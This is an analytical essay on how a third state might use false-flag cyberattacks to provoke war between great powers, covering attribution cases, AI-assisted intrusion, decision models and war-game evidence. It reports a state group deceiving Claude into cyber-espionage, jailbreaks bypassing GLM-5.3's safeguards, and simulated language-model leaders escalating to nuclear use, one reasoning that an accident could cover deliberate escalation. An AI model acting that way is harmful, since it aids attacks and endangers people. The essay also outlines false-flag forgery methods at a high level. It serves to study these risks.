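If AI helps analysts reach a judgment sooner, leaders may have more time to think. Both Messmer and Shanahan accept that AI could improve early warning. The benefit depends partly on whether a government uses the time saved to think or to respond faster. A tool that points out disagreements between sensors seems safer than one that resolves them automatically, although it would leave more work for people who are already busy.

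### What a mid-sized state could reach

A mid-sized state such as Iran or North Korea could plausibly create false ship tracks and satellite images. It could also interfere with navigation, at least near its own territory or from a ship. RUSI describes GPS spoofing as a standard practice of Iran's Revolutionary Guards around the Strait of Hormuz. Interference near Taiwan or in the Baltic would be riskier for Iran because it would need equipment in waters that several other countries watch closely.

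Military radar is much harder to deceive. A state with a good electronic warfare force might confuse one radar for a short time, but it would struggle to give several radars the same false picture. Probably no mid-sized state could directly deceive a great power's missile-warning satellites and ground radars at the same time.

Such a state would do better to use public data to make a real event, such as a naval encounter or a missile test, look worse. The false tracks of the Defender appeared only days before a real confrontation, and the Tehran Times fake showed a base that Iran had actually attacked. To produce a false missile warning, the state would more likely have to break into the computers and data links that carry the sensors' readings.

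## Cyberattacks made to look like another state's work

A provoker that broke into the computers that carry a great power's missile warnings would still need the victim to find the intrusion and blame the other target power for it. Most state hackers, by contrast, want to go unnoticed.

### What investigators treat as a signature

Investigators compare a new attack with earlier ones whose perpetrators they think they know, looking mainly at tools, infrastructure, language, working hours and choice of target. An imitator can copy all of these to some degree, though some are much harder to copy.

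Hacking groups reuse their programs, so the same unusual code in two attacks suggests a common author. But every victim ends up with a copy of the program, and security companies often publish parts of it, so an imitator can copy a fragment fairly easily. Building a whole program that works and is consistent with a group's earlier ones is much harder, unless the imitator has stolen the group's source code.

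Infrastructure means the servers and internet addresses an attacker works through. Anyone can rent a server in another country, so its location is weak evidence of who carried out an attack. A server that a known group is using at the time is much better evidence, because an imitator would have to break into it.

Language is a weak clue because anyone can leave a few words of Russian or Korean in a program. Working hours are easy to fake in a single file, since a user can set a computer's clock to any time, but to fake them over several months a team would have to keep the other country's hours. The choice of target may reveal a motive, but a provoker would choose a target that the state it wants to frame would also want to attack.

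Because any single clue may be false, investigators look for clues that contradict each other. Governments can also use spies and intercepted messages, which forged code doesn't affect.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

A victim can blame the wrong country even when nobody has planted false evidence. In February 1998, hackers broke into unclassified US military networks while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. The FBI's internal memo *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (February 18, 1998) noted that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised "major concerns". According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, deputy defence secretary John Hamre told President Bill Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq.

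The attacks seemed to come first from Harvard and later from colleges in Utah and Texas. Investigators used a court-ordered wiretap to help trace them to two 16-year-olds in northern California. Agents searched their homes on February 25 and interviewed them in front of their parents, and both confessed. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a teenage hacker in Israel directed them. An Israeli quoted by CBS News said the hacker was motivated by curiosity and ego. The systems the attackers entered seem to have held personnel and payroll records.

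Iraq came under suspicion largely because of the timing. Hamre's warning was tentative, and the government kept investigating until it found the teenagers. But that took most of a month, and a provoker could choose a similar moment on purpose.

### TV5Monde, 2015

On April 8, 2015, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for about 18 hours. They also took over its Facebook page and posted threats to French soldiers in the name of the "CyberCaliphate", supposedly a group of Islamic State hackers. The name was plausible because Islamic State had posted a video praising the Cyber Caliphate hours earlier, according to BuzzFeed News' *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS*. "We were a couple of hours from having the whole station gone for good," the network's director, Yves Bigot, said later, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers,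 Not ISIS*.

DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015) reported that by June, French investigators suspected Russia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde* reported that the attackers had apparently typed their code in Cyrillic during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg. Those clues would have been easy to plant. The security company FireEye found more persuasive evidence in the CyberCaliphate's website, which used the same block of internet addresses as APT28, a Russian hacking group, along with a server and a domain registrar that APT28 had used before (Security Affairs' *FireEye claims Russian APT28 hacked France’s TV5Monde Channel*).

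The French government did not formally blame Russian military intelligence until April 28, 2025, ten years after the attack. Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services* (2025) notes that this was the first time Paris had made such an accusation against Moscow based on its own intelligence. The false name had little chance of starting a new conflict because France was already fighting Islamic State.

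### The Winter Olympics, 2018

Just before the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, destructive malware disabled some of the Games' computer systems and shut down display monitors. The attack appeared to come from North Korea, which is still formally at war with South Korea.

The disguise began to fail within days. SecurityWeek reported that security companies had found code resembling the work of several unrelated groups, including Chinese ones. On February 14, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that this mixture might indicate a false flag. Later that month, US intelligence sources said that Russian military spies had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean, according to IT Pro's *Kaspersky* (2018).

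The best evidence against North Korea was a hidden record of how the program was built, which some programming tools add. It matched a record in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the record did not fit the rest of the program. They concluded on the company's research site, Securelist, that someone had copied it from the older malware. One of the researchers, Vitaly Kamluk, told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*). This seems too gloomy, since Kaspersky had just exposed the forgery.

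South Korea did not retaliate against the North, and the leaders of the two countries met that April. Britain publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, as CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records.

This case looks the most like an attempt at catalytic escalation, because a third country framed one state for an attack on its adversary. But there is no evidence that Russia wanted a Korean war. Kaspersky could only guess at the motive. It thought the attackers were most likely testing whether their disguise could fool researchers, so that they could make better ones later.

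### Borrowing another state's hackers, 2019 and 2024

The Russian group Turla has a more thorough method of breaking into other hackers' operations and using them. In October 2019 the American and British governments reported that Turla had been using tools that were "very likely Iranian in origin". The Iranians probably did not know, according to Infoblox's *Turla APT Exploits Iranian APT Tools* (2019). Turla had broken into the servers an Iranian group used to control its spying. This gave Turla access to the group's existing victims and the code it would need to build "Iranian" tools of its own, according to Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019).

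An investigator who saw only the stolen tools would have blamed Iran, but Turla made the mistake of mixing them with its own equipment. The NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019) describes computers on which a spying program was first installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers later connected to that program. Some of the victims' computers also contained Snake, one of Turla's own tools. The American and British governments responded by publishing what they knew.

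In December 2022 the same group, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, broke into a server belonging to Pakistani hackers. It eventually got into 33 of their control servers, according to the telecommunications company Lumen, which counted this as the fourth such case since 2019. Microsoft and Lumen exposed the operation two years after it began, partly by tracing Secret Blizzard's traffic to the Pakistani servers. No government is known to have retaliated against Pakistan. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) concludes that Secret Blizzard borrows other groups' servers and tools purely for espionage.

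This method could be much more dangerous than the Olympic forgery because the servers and tools are genuine. If someone had used the same Pakistani servers to damage an Indian military network during the fighting of May 2025, Indian investigators would have traced the attack to equipment that Pakistani hackers really used. They might have found the truth, as Microsoft and Lumen did, but only long after the fighting had ended.

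Nothing suggests that the people behind any of these attacks wanted to start a war. The Californian teenagers had no political aim, and Turla wanted secrets. The Russian hackers in the other two cases probably wanted to do damage without taking the blame, and any convincing scapegoat would have worked. A state trying to set two others against each other needs the victim to blame one country in particular and to be angry or frightened enough to strike back. An attack on a television station or a sporting event is unlikely to provoke that reaction.

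### Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

An intrusion into a military network could be far more frightening, especially if nuclear forces depend on that network. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined this problem in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share equipment or are otherwise hard to separate. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both a nuclear missile aimed at the United States and a conventional missile aimed at an American base in Asia. Some communications satellites carry orders to both kinds of force.

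The warning satellites also help American defences shoot down conventional missiles, so an enemy whose missiles were being intercepted would have an ordinary military reason to attack the satellites. But Washington might think the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning or nuclear command systems.

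The purpose of a computer intrusion can also be hard to determine, because spying and sabotage both require access to the network and may both involve hidden code that waits for instructions. If American officials found such code in a warning network, they might be unable to tell whether the intruder wanted to read the data or to shut the network down at the start of an attack. Even after removing the code, they could not be sure they had found all of it. A country that relied on launch on warning would have even more reason to worry, since it might lose the warning its plans depended on.

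Acton's main concern is inadvertent escalation, in which one great power spies on another without expecting the intrusion to look like preparation for war. A provoker could create the same fear deliberately, without damaging anything, by planting code that the victim finds and attributes to its rival. The victim would then have to work out who planted the code and why, and might identify the provoker too late to prevent escalation.

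Provoking a conflict with a disguised cyberattack would probably not be easy. The most sensitive military networks are usually isolated from the public internet. Great powers also expect their rivals to spy on these networks, so finding an intruder might lead to a frantic search and an angry phone call but no military response. Cyberattacks have seldom led governments to use force.

Timing would be difficult as well. The attackers who shut down TV5Monde had first entered its network on January 23, about eleven weeks earlier. A provoker might wait just as long for its victim to notice an intrusion, and by then the crisis it hoped to exploit could be over. It could make the intrusion more obvious, but American officials might then doubt that Chinese spies would be so careless.

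### What AI changes about breaking in

AI has made it much easier to break into a network. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations. The group succeeded against a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, while its human operators spent two to ten minutes checking the results and approving the next step.

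The AI also made mistakes that matter for deception. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, and it occasionally invented data. A spy can check such results and discard the bad ones, but in a false-flag operation, an invented detail might end up in the planted evidence and expose the deception.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests on its hardest simulated company network, which it had built without any deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the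 model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. A military warning network would have people watching it and would probably be harder to reach. Even so, the models needed no human help, and any state could easily afford a few hundred dollars.

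A provoker would probably prefer not to use a model that runs on an American company's computers. Anthropic found the Chinese group because it could see what its customers were asking Claude to do. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot see what they ask it to do. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

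The leading open-weight model in Epoch's comparison was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model built working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

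If the gap stays at six or seven months, a state such as Iran or North Korea could have something as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its earlier estimate whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability. But a September 2026 Anthropic report on the misuse of its models found that AI had already removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop (2026).

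### What AI changes about imitation

None of this means that AI can pass off one state's attack as another's. The Chinese group in Anthropic's report used a false identity to deceive the AI, telling Claude that its members worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. AISI's tests measured whether a model could get into a network, not whether investigators would blame the right country afterwards.

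The closest research concerns programming style. Programmers have habits, such as how they name things and arrange their code, and software can often identify an author from them. *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018), by Lucy Simko, Luke Zettlemoyer and Tadayoshi Kohno, found that programmers with no special training in forgery could fool such software by imitating other people's code. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), by Erwin Quiring, Alwin Maier and Konrad Rieck, automated this deception with a program that rewrote code without changing what it did. In tests on code from 204 programmers, the program cut the accuracy of two recognition methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also make the code look like the work of a chosen person.

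Today's language models can probably do this more easily, since rewriting code is one of the things they do best. But the forgers in these studies could read samples of their targets' source code. Investigators of real attacks usually have only the finished program, which has lost much of its author's style, and an imitator may have no more than that. An AI model cannot faithfully copy a private tool it has never seen. A provoker would have to steal the tool, as Turla did, and AI may well help with the theft.

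AI could also make style less useful as evidence. The Chinese group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available hacking tools. If most states use the same tools and have similar AI models write the rest of their code, an attack will contain fewer signs of who made it. That would help attackers who only want to hide, but a provoker would find it harder to convince the victim that another state was responsible, because there would be no recognisable Chinese or Russian style to copy.

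Suppose a false flag has five parts that must all look right, and each has an 80% chance of passing inspection. If the chances are independent, then:

chance that all five pass = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If AI raised each chance to 95%, the total would rise to about 77%, so modest improvements in each part would add up to a large one. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that a spy or an intercepted message exposes the provoker. The total then falls to about 39%, and better code would not reduce that risk. These numbers are invented. Investigators in a hurry might also miss a mistake they would otherwise have found.

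Investigators can use AI too. Anthropic's staff used Claude to sort through the records of the Chinese campaign and mapped its extent in ten days. Software might also have detected sooner that the North Korean record in the Olympic malware did not fit the rest of the program. It would help less against a provoker who had taken over a rival's real servers and used its real tools, because the code might contain no sign of the deception.

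## How a deceived government decides whether to retaliate

Even a very convincing deception achieves nothing unless the victim acts on it. For it to end in mistaken retaliation, the victim must believe it, blame the wrong state, decide to use force, and receive no correction before it strikes. The chance of all this happening is:

chance of mistaken retaliation = chance of belief × chance of wrong blame × chance of force × chance of no correction

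Each term assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The values below are invented, with one set for a calm period and one for a crisis.

| Condition | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The victim believes the deception | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It blames the wrong state | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| It decides to use force | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No correction arrives before it strikes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All four together | 0.0018 | 0.0375 |

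About one attempt in 560 succeeds in the calm period, compared with about one in 27 in the crisis. The overall chance of success rises about twentyfold, even though no single condition becomes more than three times as likely.

The four steps are not independent, because fear of the rival affects all of them. A government that already expects an attack will more readily believe the evidence, blame the rival and strike back, and if it decides quickly, there is less time for a correction to arrive. If the world is calm 90% of the time and in crisis 10% of the time, averaging each row and then multiplying the averages gives about 0.0028. The true average is 0.0054, nearly twice as much, because the dangerous values all occur together. A patient provoker would have an even better chance than that, since it can wait for a crisis.

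The connection between the steps can also reduce the danger, because a government seriously considering force has more reason to check its evidence. American officials checked theirs when they suspected Iraq in the Solar Sunrise case.

Even mistaken retaliation is not yet a war between the target powers, because the innocent state still has to decide whether to hit back.

### The blame game

A government may accuse a suspect before it is sure, because doing nothing also has drawbacks. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a "blame game" between a possible attacker, A, and a victim, B. Blame can mean anything from a public accusation to a counterattack. It hurts A only if A is "vulnerable", for example because B can hit back at A's networks or because exposure would embarrass A.

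If B does not know whether A is vulnerable, its choice depends on four quantities:

- v is B's estimate of the chance that A is vulnerable.
- g is what B gains by blaming a vulnerable A.
- C is what B loses by blaming an A that it cannot hurt. B might look weak, or A might retaliate.
- n is what B loses by doing nothing, such as public anger at its inaction.

Blaming A brings B an average of v × g − (1 − v) × C, while doing nothing brings it −n. Blame is the better choice when:

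v > (C − n) / (g + C)

For example, B might lose 10 from a failed accusation (C = 10) and gain 5 from a successful one (g = 5). If B would lose only 1 by doing nothing, it should blame A when it is more than 60% confident that A is vulnerable. If B would lose 6 by doing nothing, the threshold falls to 27%. The threshold reaches zero when B would lose as much by doing nothing as from a failed accusation. The formula leaves out the damage from the original attack because B has suffered it whatever it does next. A more destructive attack makes blame more attractive only if it changes one of the other terms, most obviously by making inaction harder to defend.

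Political pressure therefore matters even when it adds nothing to the evidence. Edwards and colleagues cite the theft of Democratic Party documents in 2016. Mounting public pressure led the US government to blame Russia, although President Barack Obama doubted that shaming it would work. Syria, by contrast, chose not to blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. It probably knew who was responsible, but it had no good way to respond and would have looked weak if it had accused Israel and done nothing.

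An important limit of the formula for catalytic war is that v measures whether the suspect can be hurt, not whether it is guilty. The model also leaves out cases in which B blames A despite knowing that A is innocent, as Saudi Arabia and its partners may have done to Qatar in 2017.

Guilt can be added with one more assumption, that blaming an innocent state costs B as much as blaming one it cannot hurt. B then gains only if the suspect is both guilty and vulnerable. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and, separately, an 80% chance that it is vulnerable. The chance of both is 40%. That is too low to justify blame when inaction costs 1, but more than enough when it costs 6. Under pressure, B would accuse a state that it thinks is as likely to be innocent as guilty. (A later model by Sandeep Baliga and colleagues deals with uncertainty about guilt directly.)

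In the original model, a third party can break a peace only if each side in turn finds its next step worthwhile. B must believe that A attacked it and decide that blaming A is worthwhile. A must then decide that attacking B is worthwhile. If A is vulnerable and B is confident that it is, A attacks only if it would gain more from the attack than it would lose when B blamed it. If B is not confident, A may attack in the hope that B will not blame it. If B cannot hurt A, the model has A always attack. This is too simple, because real governments have many other reasons not to attack each other.

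Nuclear powers could lose so much in a war that, by this logic, peace between them should usually survive a false accusation. The exception is when one state thinks its rival will attack regardless, because holding back would not prevent the loss.

### Kahn's stops and today's nuclear forces

Kahn's second objection was that Washington and Moscow would build slow-reacting forces and have many points at which they could stop before all-out war. He was too optimistic about speed, since both countries now keep forces ready to launch on warning. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its forces were traditionally slow to react because it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. But the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described a move towards launch on warning, supported by new silos and early-warning satellites.

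A government that detects incoming missiles has traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify the attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The commentary argues that hypersonic glide weapons cut this to less than ten minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. That may overstate the loss of warning, since satellites can still detect the heat of the launch rocket. But ground radar would pick up the weapon later, so officials would have less time to confirm the satellite warning.

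These short times apply only to a warning of incoming missiles. A victim that finds malicious code or a suspicious video can take days to respond, unless it fears an imminent strike. Missile warnings are also the hardest evidence to fake, so the most plausible deceptions leave the most time for checking. In that respect, Kahn's objection still holds up fairly well.

One deception can make another kind of warning seem more believable. If a state mistook a false-flag cyber operation for the start of a pre-emptive strike, as Johnson (2021) imagines in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, an ordinary false alarm an hour later would reach people who were already expecting missiles.

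How long a government can safely wait also depends on how much of its force would survive a first strike. The United States could still retaliate after an attack because it has missile submarines hidden at sea. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, and China has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to AI Frontiers. Leaders in Moscow or Beijing could therefore have more reason to fear waiting too long.

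If Washington wrongly accused Moscow of an attack, Moscow might respond with threats intended to make the Americans back off, and the Americans could take those threats as further evidence of guilt. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) describes a Russian tradition of deterrence that relies on coercive signals, ambiguous doctrine and early escalation. The paper draws on Russian doctrine and official statements, so it describes a way of thinking and cannot show what a Russian president would do.

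*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch them. These commitments rule out a machine that launches by itself, but the people in control could still be wrong about who attacked them.

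### War games and surveys with people

The available evidence suggests that people are more cautious after a cyberattack than many theorists expected, though no experiment can reproduce the fear of a real nuclear crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game in which 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. More than half the players were professionals with at least fifteen years' experience. In the first scenario, a neighbouring nuclear power stirred up an uprising and seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was reportedly considering a nuclear first strike.

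Some teams learned that the enemy could disable their nuclear command system. Others could disable the enemy's, and the rest were in both situations or neither. If fear of losing control of nuclear weapons leads to their early use, the teams that were vulnerable but couldn't disable the enemy's system should have been the most likely to use them early.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert but only 9% used them, and every team that used them had a cyber weapon of its own. The rate of nuclear use was 21% among teams that had the cyber weapon and no vulnerability, and 11% among teams with both. Many players whose own system was vulnerable said this had made them more restrained, partly because they doubted their nuclear weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon was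 more dangerous than fear of one.

This is somewhat reassuring about a provoker that plants code in a warning or command network to frighten the victim. But some teams responded to their vulnerability by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. The team had removed some of Kahn's stops to make its deterrent more reliable, but under its order a third party could set off a nuclear strike with a cyberattack alone.

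In surveys, members of the public also tend to favor restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment with 800 people recruited online. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted a stronger, offensive response. In the related war games, players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

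People may think that cyberattacks do less harm, so Jacquelyn Schneider designed a survey to separate the method of attack from the harm. The survey, outlined in slides for the research company NSI (2018), described a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on a US power plant, with effects ranging from economic damage to loss of life. In a 2019 article, Sarah Kreps and Schneider concluded that the public was less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when the effects were the same. "The emerging consensus among researchers is that cyberattacks aren't unusually escalatory," Schneider wrote that year, as quoted by Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*.

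This restraint has limits. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that Americans were much more willing to support airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed people than after one that did only economic damage. Agreement between the two main parties about who was responsible also increased support for retaliation. A good deception might persuade both parties, so their agreement is not a reliable safeguard.

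The accused state's denial may not help much either. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked US military cadets how they would respond to attacks that a state could plausibly deny because it had used hackers or a proxy group. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation than they were after attacks that could not be plausibly denied, but they chose milder forms of it. An innocent state's true denial might sound exactly like the false ones the victim was used to hearing. The preference for milder retaliation is more encouraging, because a limited response leaves more room to correct the mistake.

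None of these studies tested whether people can be tricked into attacking the wrong country. In the war game, players knew which state had invaded them and which state held the cyber weapon, so they never had to ask whether a third country had planted the evidence. They also had about three hours for both scenarios, and no opponent responded to their decisions. The survey respondents were not responsible for anyone's safety, and the cadets were still in training.

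If this evidence justified lowering the chance of force in the crisis column from 0.3 to 0.1, the total would fall by two-thirds, from 0.0375 to 0.0125. The new total would still be about seven times the figure for the calm period.

### Language models as national leaders

AI models showed much less restraint in a simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

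Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. No model ever chose to concede or surrender. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

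Random accidents played a major part. An action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen. The model that had the accident knew it was unintended, but its opponent saw only the result. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident escalated each to full strategic nuclear war.

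These accidents resemble a catalytic deception in that a state sees an act its rival never meant to commit and has to guess why. The models did not always try to clear up the misunderstanding. Claude, for instance, reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one. But the rival in the game really had carried out the act, whereas in a catalytic deception it has done nothing, and there may be evidence pointing to someone else. Payne's game had no third state to suspect and no evidence to investigate, so it cannot show whether a model would see through a false flag. The paper lists crises with more than two parties as future work.

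The rules probably contributed to the very high rate of nuclear use, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that the games were all in English, and some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested.

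Jensen and colleagues used a different design and got very different results. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked for a single decision in each. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers to the escalation scenarios, though they chose nuclear threats in 8–22%, depending on the model. The models were advising real countries, and they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

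The models had to pick from a fixed list of actions that did not include asking for more information or contacting the rival privately, the responses a deceived government most needs. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether a model would recommend checking the evidence first.

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that the King's College results offer only limited insight into real escalation. Keay's simulations, which include a US–China war over Taiwan in 2030, use more detailed scenarios and draw on exercises with people. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose a regional war, and it mostly stayed limited. A deception that started a conventional war might therefore lead to nuclear use only much later, if at all. But these simulations also involve powers that know whom they are fighting.

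### Automation bias

Automation bias among officials is a likelier danger than a government letting a language model decide whether to retaliate, which no government plans to do. This bias can lead officials to act on a machine's mistaken warning without checking it, or to overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. A provoker would mainly try to exploit the first error.

Suppose an AI system wrongly identifies the attacker in 5% of cases, and an officer who checks its work carefully catches 80% of the errors. The leader then gets the wrong answer in 1% of cases. If the officer has come to trust the system and catches only 20% of the errors, the leader gets the wrong answer in 4% of cases. Now suppose a provoker has planted evidence that fools the system half the time. The careful officer lets the wrong answer through in 10% of cases, and the trusting one in 40%. These numbers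 are invented, and the careful officer might miss more of the errors caused by planted evidence than ordinary ones.

This kind of bias also weakens the rule that two sources should agree, because an officer who repeats the machine's conclusion without checking it is not an independent source.

An AI Frontiers commentary doubts that political leaders would blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment, because they rarely lack self-confidence. This is a fair point about presidents, but a catalytic deception would usually confirm what leaders already suspected, so they could accept it without overruling their own judgment. Analysts and officers could also defer too readily to AI long before the matter reached a president. The commentary also warns that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear.

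Some people prefer automation when they fear losing control, as the teams in Schneider's war game did. Zatsepina lists overconfidence in AI recommendations among the main risks in nuclear decisions, and adds that the systems' data has gaps that users may not notice, partly because governments keep some past nuclear scares secret.

There is little direct evidence of how strong the bias would be in a nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental war games on how AI influences decision-makers. To apply to catalytic escalation, such a game would need a hidden third party and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong about who attacked.

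The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues suggests one reason for officials to be careful with a model's advice. The researchers asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes a non-nuclear option. An official who asked only once would see a single confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

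## How attribution is done and how long it takes

A government under attack is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country if it can work out in time who was responsible. For a cyberattack, that means identifying the machines the attack came through, the people operating them, and the government, if any, that gave the order.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin 2016) uses an invented case to show how different the answers to "who did it?" can be. Someone breaks into a Pentagon computer in San Francisco through a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an eighty-four-year-old woman. The man controlling her machine is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, who mentioned having problems with something at the San Francisco facility.

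Investigators could probably trace the machines, and with luck they might identify George. But even someone who knows the whole story can't say for certain whether Russia attacked the United States, because the two men at dinner never discussed hacking.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. Technical specialists study how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts combine those findings with other information and develop competing explanations of the operation. Senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and should challenge the explanations they receive. The work often moves back and forth between these layers, since a new theory about the motive may lead the specialists to re-examine the code.

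Attribution is therefore a matter of degree, and confidence tends to fall as the questions become more political. Suppose investigators are 95% sure which machines the attackers used. If they have the right machines, they are 80% sure who was operating them, and if they are right about that too, they are 60% sure which government gave the order. Their confidence in the whole chain is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. A leader who hears only that the technical evidence is excellent could badly overestimate the case against the government. (Rid and Buchanan are wary of this kind of arithmetic, which can suggest more precision than the evidence allows. They prefer that analysts use words of probability and admit what they do not know.)

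Investigators can also let prejudice fill gaps in the evidence. In one of their examples, Saudi investigators discover that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without evidence, that Iran was behind it. A provoker would hope for the same kind of assumption. When enough is at stake, a government can have a second team repeat the whole investigation, but that takes time.

### Intelligence from inside the attacker's networks

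Most technical clues come from the victim's own computers, where a careful attacker has some control over what investigators find. Intercepted emails or phone calls between the people who ordered the operation are harder to fake and can show what they wanted.

The FBI was at first overwhelmed by its investigation of Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against American government networks that came to light in 1998. The Defense Department joined in early 1999 and added intercepted communications, reports from human sources, and old overhead images, which analysts checked for newly installed communications equipment at suspicious buildings. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider range of intelligence made it possible to link the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

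A government can also place monitoring equipment in networks that a likely attacker might use. Lin notes that such equipment reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. But the government has to decide beforehand which states to watch, so it might miss a provoker it did not suspect.

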